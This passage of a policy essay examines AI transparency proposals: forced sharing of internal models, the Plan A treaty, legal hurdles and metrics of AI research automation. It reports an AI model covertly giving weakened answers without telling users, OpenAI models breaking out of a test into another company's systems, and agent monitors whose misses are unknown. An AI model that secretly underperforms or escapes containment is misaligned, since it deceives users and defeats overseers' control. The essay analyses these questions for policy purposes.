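A company could technically comply with the rule while serving rivals a weaker version of its model. Anthropic did something close to this in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. According to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026), the model gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests about frontier AI development without notifying the user. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the affected subjects, which included training infrastructure and AI chip design. Outsiders knew about the practice because Anthropic had described it in a 319-page system card. After researchers criticised the practice,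 the company apologised and made the limits visible.

Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* reports that Anthropic cited safety as its reason, fearing that Claude would speed up other developers who might lack comparable safeguards. Critics suspected that it wanted to hold back competitors. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while denying others the same help. Opening its internal models to rivals would remove that advantage, but it would also require Anthropic to give help it considered dangerous.

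Inspectors would find it difficult to detect such weakening by sampling requests at random. Anthropic estimated that its limits affected about 0.03% of traffic. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 requests would have only a 26% chance of including any affected ones. Inspectors would do better to send the same AI research tasks through an employee's account and a rival's account, then compare the answers.

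Special hardware might help confirm that employees and rivals are using identical model weights. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a test of a similar system by Google and AVERI, an institute that works on AI evaluation. They used a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer designed to keep its contents private. Both sides could approve the code before Google's model weights and AVERI's encrypted questions went in.

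Such a test could not rule out a stronger model on another of the company's machines. The essay describes the rule as relatively easy to verify, since inspectors need only check that a model available inside one company is also available to the others. That is reasonable for models the inspectors know about, but to find any others they would need records of the company's computers and projects, or employees willing to report a violation. The essay concedes that the US government lacks the technical capacity to verify rules on internal models.

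The definition of internal use would create another loophole. A company could describe a model as still in training or testing while using its output to build the next one. It might also train a model on confidential material, as with Google's coding models trained on its private code, which The Decoder reports Google cannot release publicly. Rivals might extract some of that code by querying the models if the rule covered them, but exempting them would let a company keep its best model to itself by training it on some private code.

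### Prices, membership and China

A company could also set a price that no rival would pay. Claude Fable 5 cost $50 per million output tokens at release. At that price, a rival running 1,000 copies continuously, each writing 100 tokens a second, would pay about $158 million a year for output. At 20 times the price, it would pay more than $3 billion a year.

A regulator could limit the price to the cost of running the model, but the developer might then claim to have too few chips. If four rivals each used the model as much as the developer's own staff did, the developer would need five times as much computing power. Nardo (2026), in *Model access for third parties*, expects outside organisations to manage rising costs if companies charge no markup. Rival companies could probably manage these costs too, but they would also need guaranteed capacity.

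The law would have to define which companies qualify. Including only today's leaders would strengthen them against newcomers, but if any company that trained a large model qualified, some might train one mainly to gain access to better ones. Each additional company would also increase the number of people who could misuse a dangerous model. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* favours more oversight of internal models while protecting them from rival companies as well as hackers.

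Users could also train their own models to imitate the shared model's answers. The Information reports that Meta told teams to pause some tasks that used Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, because the output might enter Meta's training data and cause disputes with Anthropic and OpenAI. Internal model transparency would make such disputes more serious. A ban on imitation would be hard to enforce, and without one, rivals would gain their own imitation of the shared model in addition to access to it.

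If only American companies had to share, Chinese companies could keep automating research privately while the American leader gave up part of its advantage over its domestic rivals. The essay suggests extending the rule to China and predicts that Chinese companies would welcome it, because followers gain most from sharing. American companies therefore have reason to resist, since they would give China their best models and have to trust that it was not hiding better ones.

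### Would sharing slow progress?

The writer concedes that the rule would probably speed up total AI progress at first by making lagging companies competitive again. In the two-company example, DeepMind builds a better science model than either company would have had without sharing. A slowdown would come only later, if companies spent less on improving coding models.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how long that might take. Suppose four companies each produce one unit of research a year, and the leader's coding model triples its output. Together they produce six units without sharing and 12 with it. Suppose also that, without the rule, better tools would double this output every year. Under the rule, output starts higher but grows more slowly:

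| Annual growth in output under the rule | Output falls below the level without the rule after | Total progress since the start falls behind after |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.5 years | 2.5 years |
| 50% | 2.4 years | 3.7 years |
| 100% (no free-riding) | Never | Never |

Even strong free-riding would therefore take years to cancel the initial gain. The calculation probably exaggerates the gain, because lagging companies would spend some time repeating the leader's work. But if extremely capable AI were only two years away, the rule could make it arrive sooner.

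A lagging company would gain less at first if the rule began early. Nardo uses a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate how much internal models might speed up software research. In June 2028, the best internal model would speed up research 2.8 times, compared with about 2 times for a model three months older. By February 2029, the best model would provide a speed-up of 84 times and the older one 9 times. Immediate access would therefore multiply a lagging company's speed-up by about 1.4 in June 2028 and about nine in February 2029. The dates are speculative, but the widening gap is a reason for a government to adopt such a rule before research automation is well advanced.

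Sharing internal models would make it less likely that one company gets far ahead of the rest. But the writer admits that it could also leave more companies near the frontier, and they would find it harder to agree on a slowdown.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies whether companies can restrain themselves when they cannot see each other's internal models. In its mathematical model, two companies choose how fast to develop AI, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), while safety advances at a fixed speed *g*. If AI gets ahead of safety, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits. A company that secretly develops at full speed for a time *L* before its rival notices gains a lead of *L* × (1 − *g*). For example, if safety advances at half speed and the rival notices after six months, the lead equals three months of work at full speed.

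Faster disclosure matters only at intermediate levels of risk. If the risk is low enough, the companies cannot sustain restraint however quickly they see each other's progress, and if it is high enough, they can sustain it even when they see that progress after a long delay. In between, restraint is possible only if the delay is short, and even then both companies might race. In the same researchers' earlier model, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), which Clark summarises, faster news can sometimes make restraint harder because it makes each company more eager to stop second.

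The companies in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* observe each other's progress but do not use each other's models. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that a company could embed an outside evaluator to track its internal research. This would shorten the delay before rivals learn of its progress without giving lagging companies a powerful research tool, though the company that first automated AI research would keep its advantage.

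## Whether governments and companies would accept the most open proposals

The treaty needed for total research transparency and the law needed for internal model transparency would both take something valuable from today's leading AI companies, so governments would probably have to impose them against the companies' wishes.

The Plan A scenario describes why a government might accept such a proposal. In the scenario, AI companies grow so large that AI becomes the main issue in the 2028 presidential election, and the winner carries out the policy he or she campaigned on. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a forum essay, outlines how events might develop from there. Frightening new models and anxiety about jobs increase the demand for action, and the two governments hurriedly agree on a crude temporary deal, which they gradually turn into a lasting one.

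### What the plan's writers think of its chances

The AI Futures Project calls Plan A "plausible enough to aim for", but its members think it will probably not happen. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that individual authors give it a 3% to 15% chance. It also reports that the group estimates about a 48% chance that an agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. One of the plan's writers, replying to a reader, gave a figure close to the second, about 50% by 2040.

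The range for adoption is less settled. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, which accompanies a late July 2026 interview with Kokotajlo, gives 5% to 20% for Plan A "or something like it". That looser definition may explain part of the difference.

On these figures, the chance of a deal that governments adopt and that still works ten years later is between about 1.6% and 10%. Total research transparency is less likely still, because the deal could go ahead without it. In a discussion of the plan, one of its authors agreed that full publication would be harder to achieve than filtered transparency and wrote that it was "NOT a load bearing part of Plan A". If half of all such deals included full publication, the top of the range would fall to about 5%.

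Kevin Frazier, who interviewed Kokotajlo for Lawfare on 3 August 2026, said that Kokotajlo had raised his estimate of the chance of Plan A from 15% to 18% after the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into another company's systems. Kokotajlo had also lowered his estimate for "Plan D", in which companies keep racing, from 30% to 20%.

Plan A therefore gained only three of the ten points that Plan D lost. The group's other options include slowing American companies by a few months while they stay ahead of China, sabotaging Chinese AI projects, and shutting down large-scale research. None of these requires a company to publish its methods. An alarming incident can make a slowdown much more likely while raising the chance of openness only a little.

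### What companies and their staff would lose

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, published nine objections to Plan A. One was that the plan assumes companies' profits would hardly suffer from having to share their intellectual property. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026), the AI Futures Project denies this and says that the plan's total research transparency and slowdown would "dramatically cut" profits in the short run. It adds that companies would earn more in the longer run, because without the plan everyone would probably be dead.

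That argument will not persuade an executive who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely. Even if the plan eliminated the danger, a company that cared only about its expected profits would give up half of them only if it thought the chance of disaster was above 50%. Executives presumably also want to stay alive, so a lower estimate could be enough for some. But Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments adopt Plan A, so he is asking companies to accept a large loss for what he considers incomplete protection.

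The group stresses that it does not propose to nationalise the companies, which would keep their buildings, model weights and income from customers. But Krier calls the result "de facto" nationalisation, and one commenter agreed. The owners would lose much of their usual control, because the companies would have to publish their discoveries and obey limits on their research.

Krier also cites Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, for the claim that better algorithms have become less important relative to computing power since about 2018. He concludes that the public has less reason to be interested in algorithms. If he is right, companies would also lose less by publishing them. But Google's refusal to disclose its computing figures suggests that companies still value their methods highly.

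Companies that have fallen behind would gain the most from the leader's methods or models, and they outnumber the leader. But a company's support for forced sharing also depends on whether it expects to lead in the future. If four companies each have an equal chance of leading, each has a three-quarters chance of being a follower, so the rule is worthwhile to them if the leader's loss is less than three times a follower's gain. A company that gives itself an even chance of leading would want the loss to be smaller than the gain. Companies raise money by telling investors that they can win, and an executive who believes this has little reason to support a rule that would reduce the benefit of winning.

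AI company employees have shown more interest in restraint than their companies' past plans would suggest. In July 2026, about 1,000 of them signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the signatories asked for governments to be able to slow AI development and to coordinate with each other in doing so. OpenAI and Anthropic broadly endorsed the letter. Kokotajlo found this very encouraging because the companies had, until recently, more or less said they would race.

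The letter is much better evidence of support for slowing down than of support for publishing secrets. A leading company might benefit from a slowdown that applied equally to everyone, since it could keep its lead while spending less to defend it, but publication would give that lead away. Employees also have personal reasons to distinguish between the two. Those who own shares would lose money if profits fell, and Plan A would make a record of employees' daily work public. Some might welcome the chance to publish again, but signing a letter about the pace of development does not commit them to supporting publication.

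### The White House and Congress

The *AI 2040 transparency plan* predicts resistance from the US executive branch because governments generally avoid giving geopolitical rivals information those rivals could use against them. The plan could also reduce a president's power over companies at home, which it describes as an advantage.

In an exchange about the plan, Krier argued that it treats companies concentrating power as a danger but gives the state the tools for repression, such as network taps (devices that record the traffic in a datacentre). He thought the monitoring would catch countries that broke the agreement but do little to stop a government from abusing its new powers.

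*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* replies that the president already has these powers. He could take control of a company under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence, or use export controls to block the release of a model. The government can also already look inside American datacentres. The taps would let the public and foreign governments see the same things. A commenter objected that a president who used these powers now would lose a great deal of political support and might be defeated in court.

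If the group is right, the White House has a further reason to refuse. Publication would help judges, members of Congress and companies that are out of favour, but the president's officials would negotiate the treaty, and they would be giving up the ability to pressure companies without anyone seeing how.

Friedman doubts that an alarmed president could carry out the plan. AI companies and datacentres are privately owned, Congress controls legislation and spending, and the states influence energy supply and construction. A formal treaty requires the consent of two thirds of the Senate, so 34 senators could block it. A president could sign an executive agreement instead, but the next president could abandon it, which is a serious weakness in a deal meant to last a decade.

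He also argues that a government can be very good at one task and bad at another. China can direct companies and build infrastructure quickly, but it is poorly suited to independent audits and honest disclosure of military work. The United States has stronger courts and more private expertise, but is less able to direct industry. Plan A needs both countries to have all of these strengths. Outside experts could supply some of the knowledge that regulators lack, but not the legal authority or staff to enforce decisions.

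Krier would prefer governments to proceed by trial and error, with precautions for a few narrow risks such as engineered diseases. The group answers that its plan would allow about ten more years of trial and error, with the evidence available to everyone. One reader of the exchange pointed out that compulsory publication is itself a very large change to make at the start. The objection is fair because trial and error works best with changes that a government can reverse.

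Congress has more experience with forcing rivals to share. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required local telephone companies to lease parts of their networks to competitors at regulated prices. The companies fought the rules in court, and the Supreme Court did not approve the method for setting prices until *Verizon v. FCC* in 2002. Congress can evidently make companies help their competitors, but a six-year dispute over the price of internal models would last longer than Kokotajlo expects companies to take to automate AI research. The telephone companies were also established local monopolies, whereas several AI companies compete for the lead.

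### Trade secrets and compelled speech

Companies that lost in Congress could still go to court. The US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without fair compensation, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that this protection can cover trade secrets. To sell its pesticides, Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency data about them, and Congress had passed a law that allowed the agency to disclose some of that data.

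The result depended on how the law protected data when Monsanto submitted it. The law guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets submitted between 1972 and 1978, so disclosing them could amount to a taking. After 1978, companies had notice that the agency might disclose their data. Monsanto had no claim for data it submitted after that, because it had accepted this condition in exchange for permission to sell its products. Where it had a claim, it could seek compensation but could not stop the disclosure in advance.

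A government that wanted total research transparency could try the same approach. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that under the plan all newly made AI chips would go to transparent datacentres. A company that accepted these chips would know that it had to publish the research it did with them. Without paying compensation, the government would find it harder to make the company publish methods it had already developed in private. That compensation could be enormous if the company's value rests largely on those methods.

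Courts may also reject the condition itself. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies report each brand's ingredients and allowed the state to publish them. The court did so even though the law was meant to protect smokers' health, a purpose at least as concrete as preventing a future AI disaster.

The First Amendment limits what the government can force companies to say. Since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), courts have given the government more room to make businesses disclose factual, uncontroversial information about what they sell. They are more suspicious of laws that require a company to express a judgement. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled subjects such as hate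 speech. A law that required AI companies to publish code and training logs would therefore probably raise a more serious question about property than about speech, while speech might be the more serious question for a law that made them state how dangerous their models were.

xAI has used both arguments against AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to post a summary of the data they used to train generative AI. The company sued in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He accepted that information about training data could in principle be a trade secret, but found that xAI had not shown enough about its own data to justify an order. This is only modest encouragement for supporters of full publication. AB 2013 asks for a general summary, and a company told to publish nearly all its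 research would have little trouble naming secrets that it stood to lose.

Companies could less easily object that internal model transparency would expose their secrets, because rivals would use the model without seeing its code or weights. They could still argue that the government was taking the use of their property, especially if it set a low price for access.

### What China would gain and lose

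Friedman's main objection is that the United States and China might not agree on how to divide the benefits. Plan A would give China access to American algorithms, time for its companies to catch up and eventually a position near the frontier. These concessions might persuade China to sign, but they are also the ones Washington is most likely to refuse. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like an attempt to hold China back, enforced by inspectors. Better monitoring would not help if no division were acceptable to both sides.

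Krier made a similar objection, and the group replied that the present situation is terrible for China. The group expects Chinese leaders to recognise this as AI improves and the United States stays ahead. Friedman considers this reasoning too simple because it assumes that people who disagree with the group lack information. Chinese leaders might understand the dangers and still prefer weaker AI that they control. An international system could expose their research, restrict their military and weaken the Communist Party's control.

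The group's argument becomes stronger as the American lead grows, since China then has more to fear from an unrestricted race. But a larger lead also means the United States would give up more by sharing its methods, so the developments that would make China eager for a deal could make Washington less willing to offer one. Fear of losing control of its own AI might change this, but American officials would have to believe the danger was real. In the discussion of Krier's objections, one of the plan's writers said most of the disagreement depended on whether such powerful AI was possible. A critic answered that he believed it was possible and still doubted the plan.

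The group does not expect American consent by default. In each of its short scenarios for the options without a deal between the United States and China, negotiations fail because the United States will not let China verify American compliance, according to 80,000 Hours. Filtered transparency would not solve this problem, because it would also put Chinese auditors inside American research sites. Full publication would require a further concession, since every other country, including Russia, could also read the results.

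Past nuclear treaties give some support to the idea that a leading power might restrain itself. In the *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* interview, Kokotajlo argued that the United States has stronger reasons to do so with AI. He thinks AI could turn on its owner or help a president become a dictator, both of which are much less likely with a nuclear arsenal. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a better precedent for inspections and limits than for sharing methods, because countries with nuclear weapons promise under it not to help others build them, and so do not publish their designs.

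Commentators also disagree about how soon inspections could work. About 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large datacentres that governments could declare, and 80,000 Hours reports that the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion. Friedman replies that much of this equipment does not exist yet. He notes that the project's own assessment lists important work on physical inspections and large-scale monitoring as not started or behind schedule, although the scenario allows only about three years to move from early prototypes to worldwide enforcement.

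Friedman expects Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which are important to the supply of advanced chips, to bargain for security guarantees, access to technology and money. In case the deal collapses, the group suggests that the United States build datacentres in Mongolia and China build them in Canada, where the rival power could easily seize or destroy them. Friedman objects that the plan treats Mongolia and Canada merely as convenient locations. He also thinks that such exposed datacentres might tempt a government to strike first in a crisis.

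### Rules at home before a treaty

Kokotajlo has changed his mind about the order in which governments should act. In the Plan A scenario, Congress passes an AI Transparency Act in 2027, but nothing seriously changes the race until the United States and China reach their deal. He told Lawfare in August 2026 that this was possibly a mistake. He now thinks a deal with China would be more likely if the United States had already begun applying a good version of the rules at home, and that domestic rules might be easier to pass.

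This reverses a common argument in Washington, where opponents of regulation say the United States cannot act until it is sure China will do the same. Kokotajlo considers that position politically unrealistic because many Americans want AI regulation whatever China does. He also believes much of China's progress depends on following American companies, so slowing those companies would slow Chinese companies too.

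Public concern may not lead to openness, however. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that large parts of the public are already strongly opposed to AI, and he expects many people to support a complete shutdown. The public would benefit from disclosure because people could find out what values a company had trained into the systems they use, which he compares to reading the ingredients on a food label. But someone who fears losing a job to AI may want the research to stop and have no interest in reading it. Politicians could satisfy that person with a ban or a tax, without making companies disclose any trade secrets.

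Acting at home first also suits some kinds of disclosure much better than others. If the United States made its companies publish their methods before China agreed to do the same, China would get the main benefit of the deal without accepting inspections, and American negotiators would have less to offer. Chinese companies could also follow American progress more closely, which would shrink a lead that Kokotajlo puts at about six months. Internal model transparency would avoid this problem if it covered only American companies.

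Inspections and reports to an American regulator would give away much less. The United States could introduce them alone, learn from its mistakes and later offer China the same terms. Friedman recommends a similar approach to diplomacy, starting with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either country could withdraw. Kokotajlo's own list of immediate steps, as 80,000 Hours summarises it, would not require any company to publish an algorithm. It includes whistleblower protection, chip tracking, more AI expertise in government and a limit on the share of computing power that companies use for research.

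## Announcing what internal models can do

A company can tell the public that one of its models has gained a new ability without explaining how it built the model. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, and Daniel Kokotajlo proposed such announcements in October 2024, shortly after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill to regulate AI developers. Although Ball had criticised the bill and Kokotajlo had supported it, they agreed that people could not sensibly debate rules for AI while so few knew what the companies were building.

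### The four measures of 2024

Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024) contains their plan. Governments could require the four measures, or companies could adopt them voluntarily:

- New capabilities: when a company first observes a novel and major capability, the public should hear that it exists. A government agency could announce it without naming the company.
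- Training goals: companies should publish the documents that describe how they want their models to behave, such as the constitution Anthropic uses to train Claude.
- Safety cases: companies should publish these, with redactions if necessary, and no regulator would have to approve them.
- Whistleblower protection: employees should be able to report extreme risks or violations of the law without fear of reprisal.

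Ball gave an example of the first measure in *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Anthropic's safety plan sorts models into levels, with stricter safeguards at higher levels. If Anthropic became convinced that a model had moved from level 2 to level 3, it would announce the change but not explain how it happened. Ball cared about this limit because he feared that sharing companies' intellectual property would harm national security and economic competitiveness, and reduce the incentive to invent.

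Kokotajlo argued that AI companies should publish their training goals because chatbots can follow hidden instructions. A chatbot gives its maker's instructions priority over its user's, and the maker often tells it to keep them secret. Google's Gemini once put racially diverse people into pictures against users' wishes because of such an instruction. The result was mostly embarrassing, but the same secrecy could hide a chatbot's loyalty to the company's owner. If a company published its goals, users could tell whether odd behaviour was intentional, although the company could still leave a goal out.

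Ball and Kokotajlo disagreed about what should come next. Ball thought companies should largely govern themselves for the next couple of years, while Kokotajlo wanted governments to take some decisions away from them. Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, doubted that companies would consistently follow the disclosure rules in good faith and wanted compulsory outside testing as well.

His doubt applies especially to the first measure, because each company's own safety plan would determine which capabilities counted as major. A company could avoid announcements by setting its thresholds high. Anonymity would also prevent outsiders from asking the company how it had tested the model, even though rivals could probably guess which of the few frontier developers had built it.

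### Kokotajlo's stronger list

Kokotajlo asked for more in the AI Futures Project essay of April 2025 on secret AI development. He had kept a draft for about a year, so parts of this list may be older than his compromise with Ball. He wanted chief executives to promise publicly that they would not build human-level AI in secret, even if they could. He also suggested three commitments that would make such a promise hard to break unnoticed:

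- Once its models reached a certain benchmark score, a company would post its best internal results on a public leaderboard.
- At least 10,000 outside researchers would get closely monitored access to every model the company was still using internally. They would look for faults and work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend.
- The company would publish a safety case, keep it up to date and invite comments. Employees could criticise it online without asking for approval first.

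A leaderboard would show steady progress as well as when a model crosses a threshold, and outsiders with access to the model could check some of the scores. Unlike internal model transparency, the plan would give academics access and would not entitle rivals to use the model for their own research.

Without such rules, Kokotajlo expected a few dozen people to judge whether the newest models were trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and government officials would decide what to do about the first group's concerns. For example, they might choose whether a model should ever lie for the greater good, or whether to retrain it with a method that made its thoughts easier to monitor but required a lot of time and money. His list would leave these decisions with the same people, but many others could follow the arguments and object.

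### Why he changed his mind about openness

Kokotajlo used to think openness would be harmful because it would cause an intense race that whoever neglected safety or used AI to seize power would win. By 2025 he believed that rivals would race about as hard as they could whether or not they heard of each other's milestones. He therefore thought a serious slowdown would require an international agreement, and that keeping milestones secret would not help bring one about.

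He also expected the Chinese government to learn about American progress by spying. The Manhattan Project kept its work secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. Secrecy about AI might likewise keep American voters uninformed without stopping a foreign government from finding out. Publishing a safety case would reveal little that would help China compete in the AI race.

He wrote that two other errors had shaped his earlier view. He had thought of openness mainly as giving away weights and code, which could help terrorists, and had overlooked milder forms. He had also hoped that well-meaning people would build powerful AI first, but now thought even they would be tempted to abuse it.

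The claim that companies are already racing as fast as possible looks weaker after the events of 2026. OpenAI paused some training after its models attacked Hugging Face, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down. Companies that can choose to slow down are not at full speed, so a rival's alarming announcement could still make them go faster. The argument about spying does not depend on the racing claim, but it covers only foreign governments, not other American companies.

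### Would announcements speed up rivals?

One commenter on the essay made that objection. American companies probably do not spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project, so they could learn something new from an announcement. It could point them towards a promising line of research and help them persuade investors to fund it. Outside access to the models would also make distillation easier.

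Another commenter replied that these are good reasons for a company not to disclose alone, but that a rule for all companies should be judged differently. If the leader would use a large lead to work on safety, then helping its rivals catch up could be harmful. If it would not, the public benefit of the information might matter more. He also thought that investors and people in the industry already had a good idea of what was happening, while the wider public did not and could dismiss rumours as hype because no credible source confirmed them.

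The first commenter was not fully convinced. He suggested that information should ideally flow from reckless companies to careful ones, but a general rule would also make it flow the other way. If the careful companies now guard their secrets best, they would lose the most. He guessed there was a 2% to 20% chance that public pressure would make companies' spending on safety worse.

OpenAI's release of o1 in September 2024 shows how hard it is to announce a capability without revealing some of the method. OpenAI hid the model's chains of thought, but it showed that performance improved with more reinforcement learning (training by reward) and more time to think. About four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with comparable results on many tests. DeepSeek may have been working on the idea already, and it could query o1, so nobody can say how much the announcement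 contributed. But OpenAI disclosed more than Ball's proposal would require, and announcing only a mathematics score would have given DeepSeek less to work with.

In many cases, an announcement also gives rivals only limited extra time, because they would learn of the capability anyway when the company released the model. The extra time can be no longer than the release delay, which Kokotajlo puts at three to nine months. This limit does not apply if the company never releases the model, but the public would then learn nothing about the capability without an announcement.

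### Ten to a thousand times more brainpower

Kokotajlo claimed that his list would bring "10x-1000x more brainpower" to analysing safety cases, studying models for signs of misalignment and solving alignment problems. He did not explain the figure, but his own numbers allow a rough test. Suppose a few dozen means between 30 and 60 full-time staff, and that 10,000 outsiders each spend some share of a 40-hour week on the work:

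| Time each outsider spends | Full-time equivalent | Compared with 30 staff | Compared with 60 staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 10,000 people | 333 times | 167 times |
| 10% (4 hours a week) | 1,000 people | 33 times | 17 times |
| 1% (24 minutes a week) | 100 people | 3.3 times | 1.7 times |

The lower end of his claim is plausible. If the company had 30 staff on the problem, it would take about 70 minutes a week from each outsider. The upper end would take 30,000 people working full-time, three times his minimum of 10,000.

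Outsiders could use AI models to do more, but so could the staff, who have far more computing power. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, cites Peter Wildeford's guess that companies run their models with about 10,000 times as much computing power as members of the public can use. If AI systems did most of the safety research, 10,000 outsiders might add very little.

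Having many testers would help most with finding rare faults. Suppose a model tries to deceive its user once in 100,000 conversations. A hundred testers who each held 100 conversations would have about a 10% chance of encountering this at least once. With 10,000 testers, the chance would be almost 100%, although somebody would still have to recognise the deception.

Having more people examine a model helps less when the evidence is inside the company. In 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked there for eleven weeks, or roughly half a year of one person's work, and held about fifteen interviews. Ten thousand people with access only to the finished model could not have examined Anthropic's staffing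 records or measured how its use of computing power had changed.

Wider access also creates more opportunities for misuse. The first commenter thought monitoring could be strong if each researcher had a limited allowance and people, with AI help, read about 0.1% of the transcripts. If 10,000 researchers each produced 20 transcripts a day, people would read 200 a day. A frontier developer could afford this, but the readers would need to choose the transcripts well, because a random sample would miss most isolated abuses.

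### What companies publish about research automation

A company that could automate AI research in secret might get very far ahead before anyone noticed, so research automation is the most useful subject for early announcements. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that this requires evidence from inside the companies. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says such evidence depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases". In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose standard measures, including the share of research spending that goes to capital. They also want to know whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety work, and whether human oversight can keep up.

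Anthropic introduced an index of its own in September 2026. It uses a scale developed by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI does none of the work, to AL5, where AI does it without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, a person gives a general instruction and supervises while AI completes most of the task. Anthropic says that Claude "leads" work at this level. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

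The index shows how quickly the division of labour changed, but not how much faster the research became. If the 26% of tasks that Claude led had taken up 26% of everyone's time and now took none, the company would work only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74), because the remaining tasks would take as long as before. A larger gain would have to come from tasks that people and Claude worked on together. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress caused by AI. It estimated that progress had sped up by at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi.

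Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other work records, and used its own models to rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. A model that overstated AI's contribution would inflate the score. An outside evaluator could cheaply test the 26% figure to within about four percentage points by having people rate 400 randomly chosen tasks. But the evaluator would need access to confidential records and would need to check that Anthropic had not left out some kinds of work.

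The company also said that about 30,000 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with software tools) were doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time. An automatic monitor checked all their actions and blocked about one decision in 47,000. The agents made more than a billion decisions in August, so at least 21,000 were blocked that month. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for automated review, and people received about 50 of the most serious. These figures show much about the scale of internal use, but without an estimate of how many harmful actions the monitors missed, outsiders cannot tell whether a low rate of blocking means that the agents behaved well or that the monitors were weak.

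Anthropic allocated about 6% of its AI research computing power to safety in a sample week in July. For research driven by AI, the share was about 12%. Anthropic called both estimates conservative and warned that some safety research needs more human work than computing power. One week is also too short to show a trend.

Agent hours are an even less direct measure of progress. In an October study, Anthropic found that the agents its employees directed ran for six times as many hours as the employees worked. A Russian news report, *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), notes that running time does not prove useful work. Employees said that checking the results was becoming a serious constraint. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs* adds that agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. Human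 review had already become a bottleneck for Anthropic's code earlier in the year, when Claude was writing about 80% of it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

OpenAI uses a different measure. *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says the company has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and choose what to study. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) reports that over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. This figure is valuable because a reader who saw only the word "intern" might not expect so much intervention.

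Nobody can tell from these claims which company has automated more of its research. Anthropic reports a share of its work, while OpenAI reports the kind of task its system can do, and a company could be ahead on one measure and behind on the other. Each company also sets its own definition, so it can pick one that makes it look ahead or, if it fears regulation, behind.

### METR's check on Anthropic

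The most detailed outside check so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times that rate.

Its main public evidence is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR compared how fast the number rose for Anthropic's models before and after October 2025. The result depends considerably on which models and methods go into the comparison, as Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, also notes:

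| Estimate | Pace compared with earlier progress |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR, with newer unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, with other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |

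METR's figure of 1.9 is higher than the earlier 1.7 because it included data on new models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The increase therefore does not mean that Anthropic sped up between the two estimates. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that three recent unreleased models finished training between July and October. thezvi accepts that someone looking only at released models could argue that, apart from a jump with Claude Mythos, the pace had not changed.

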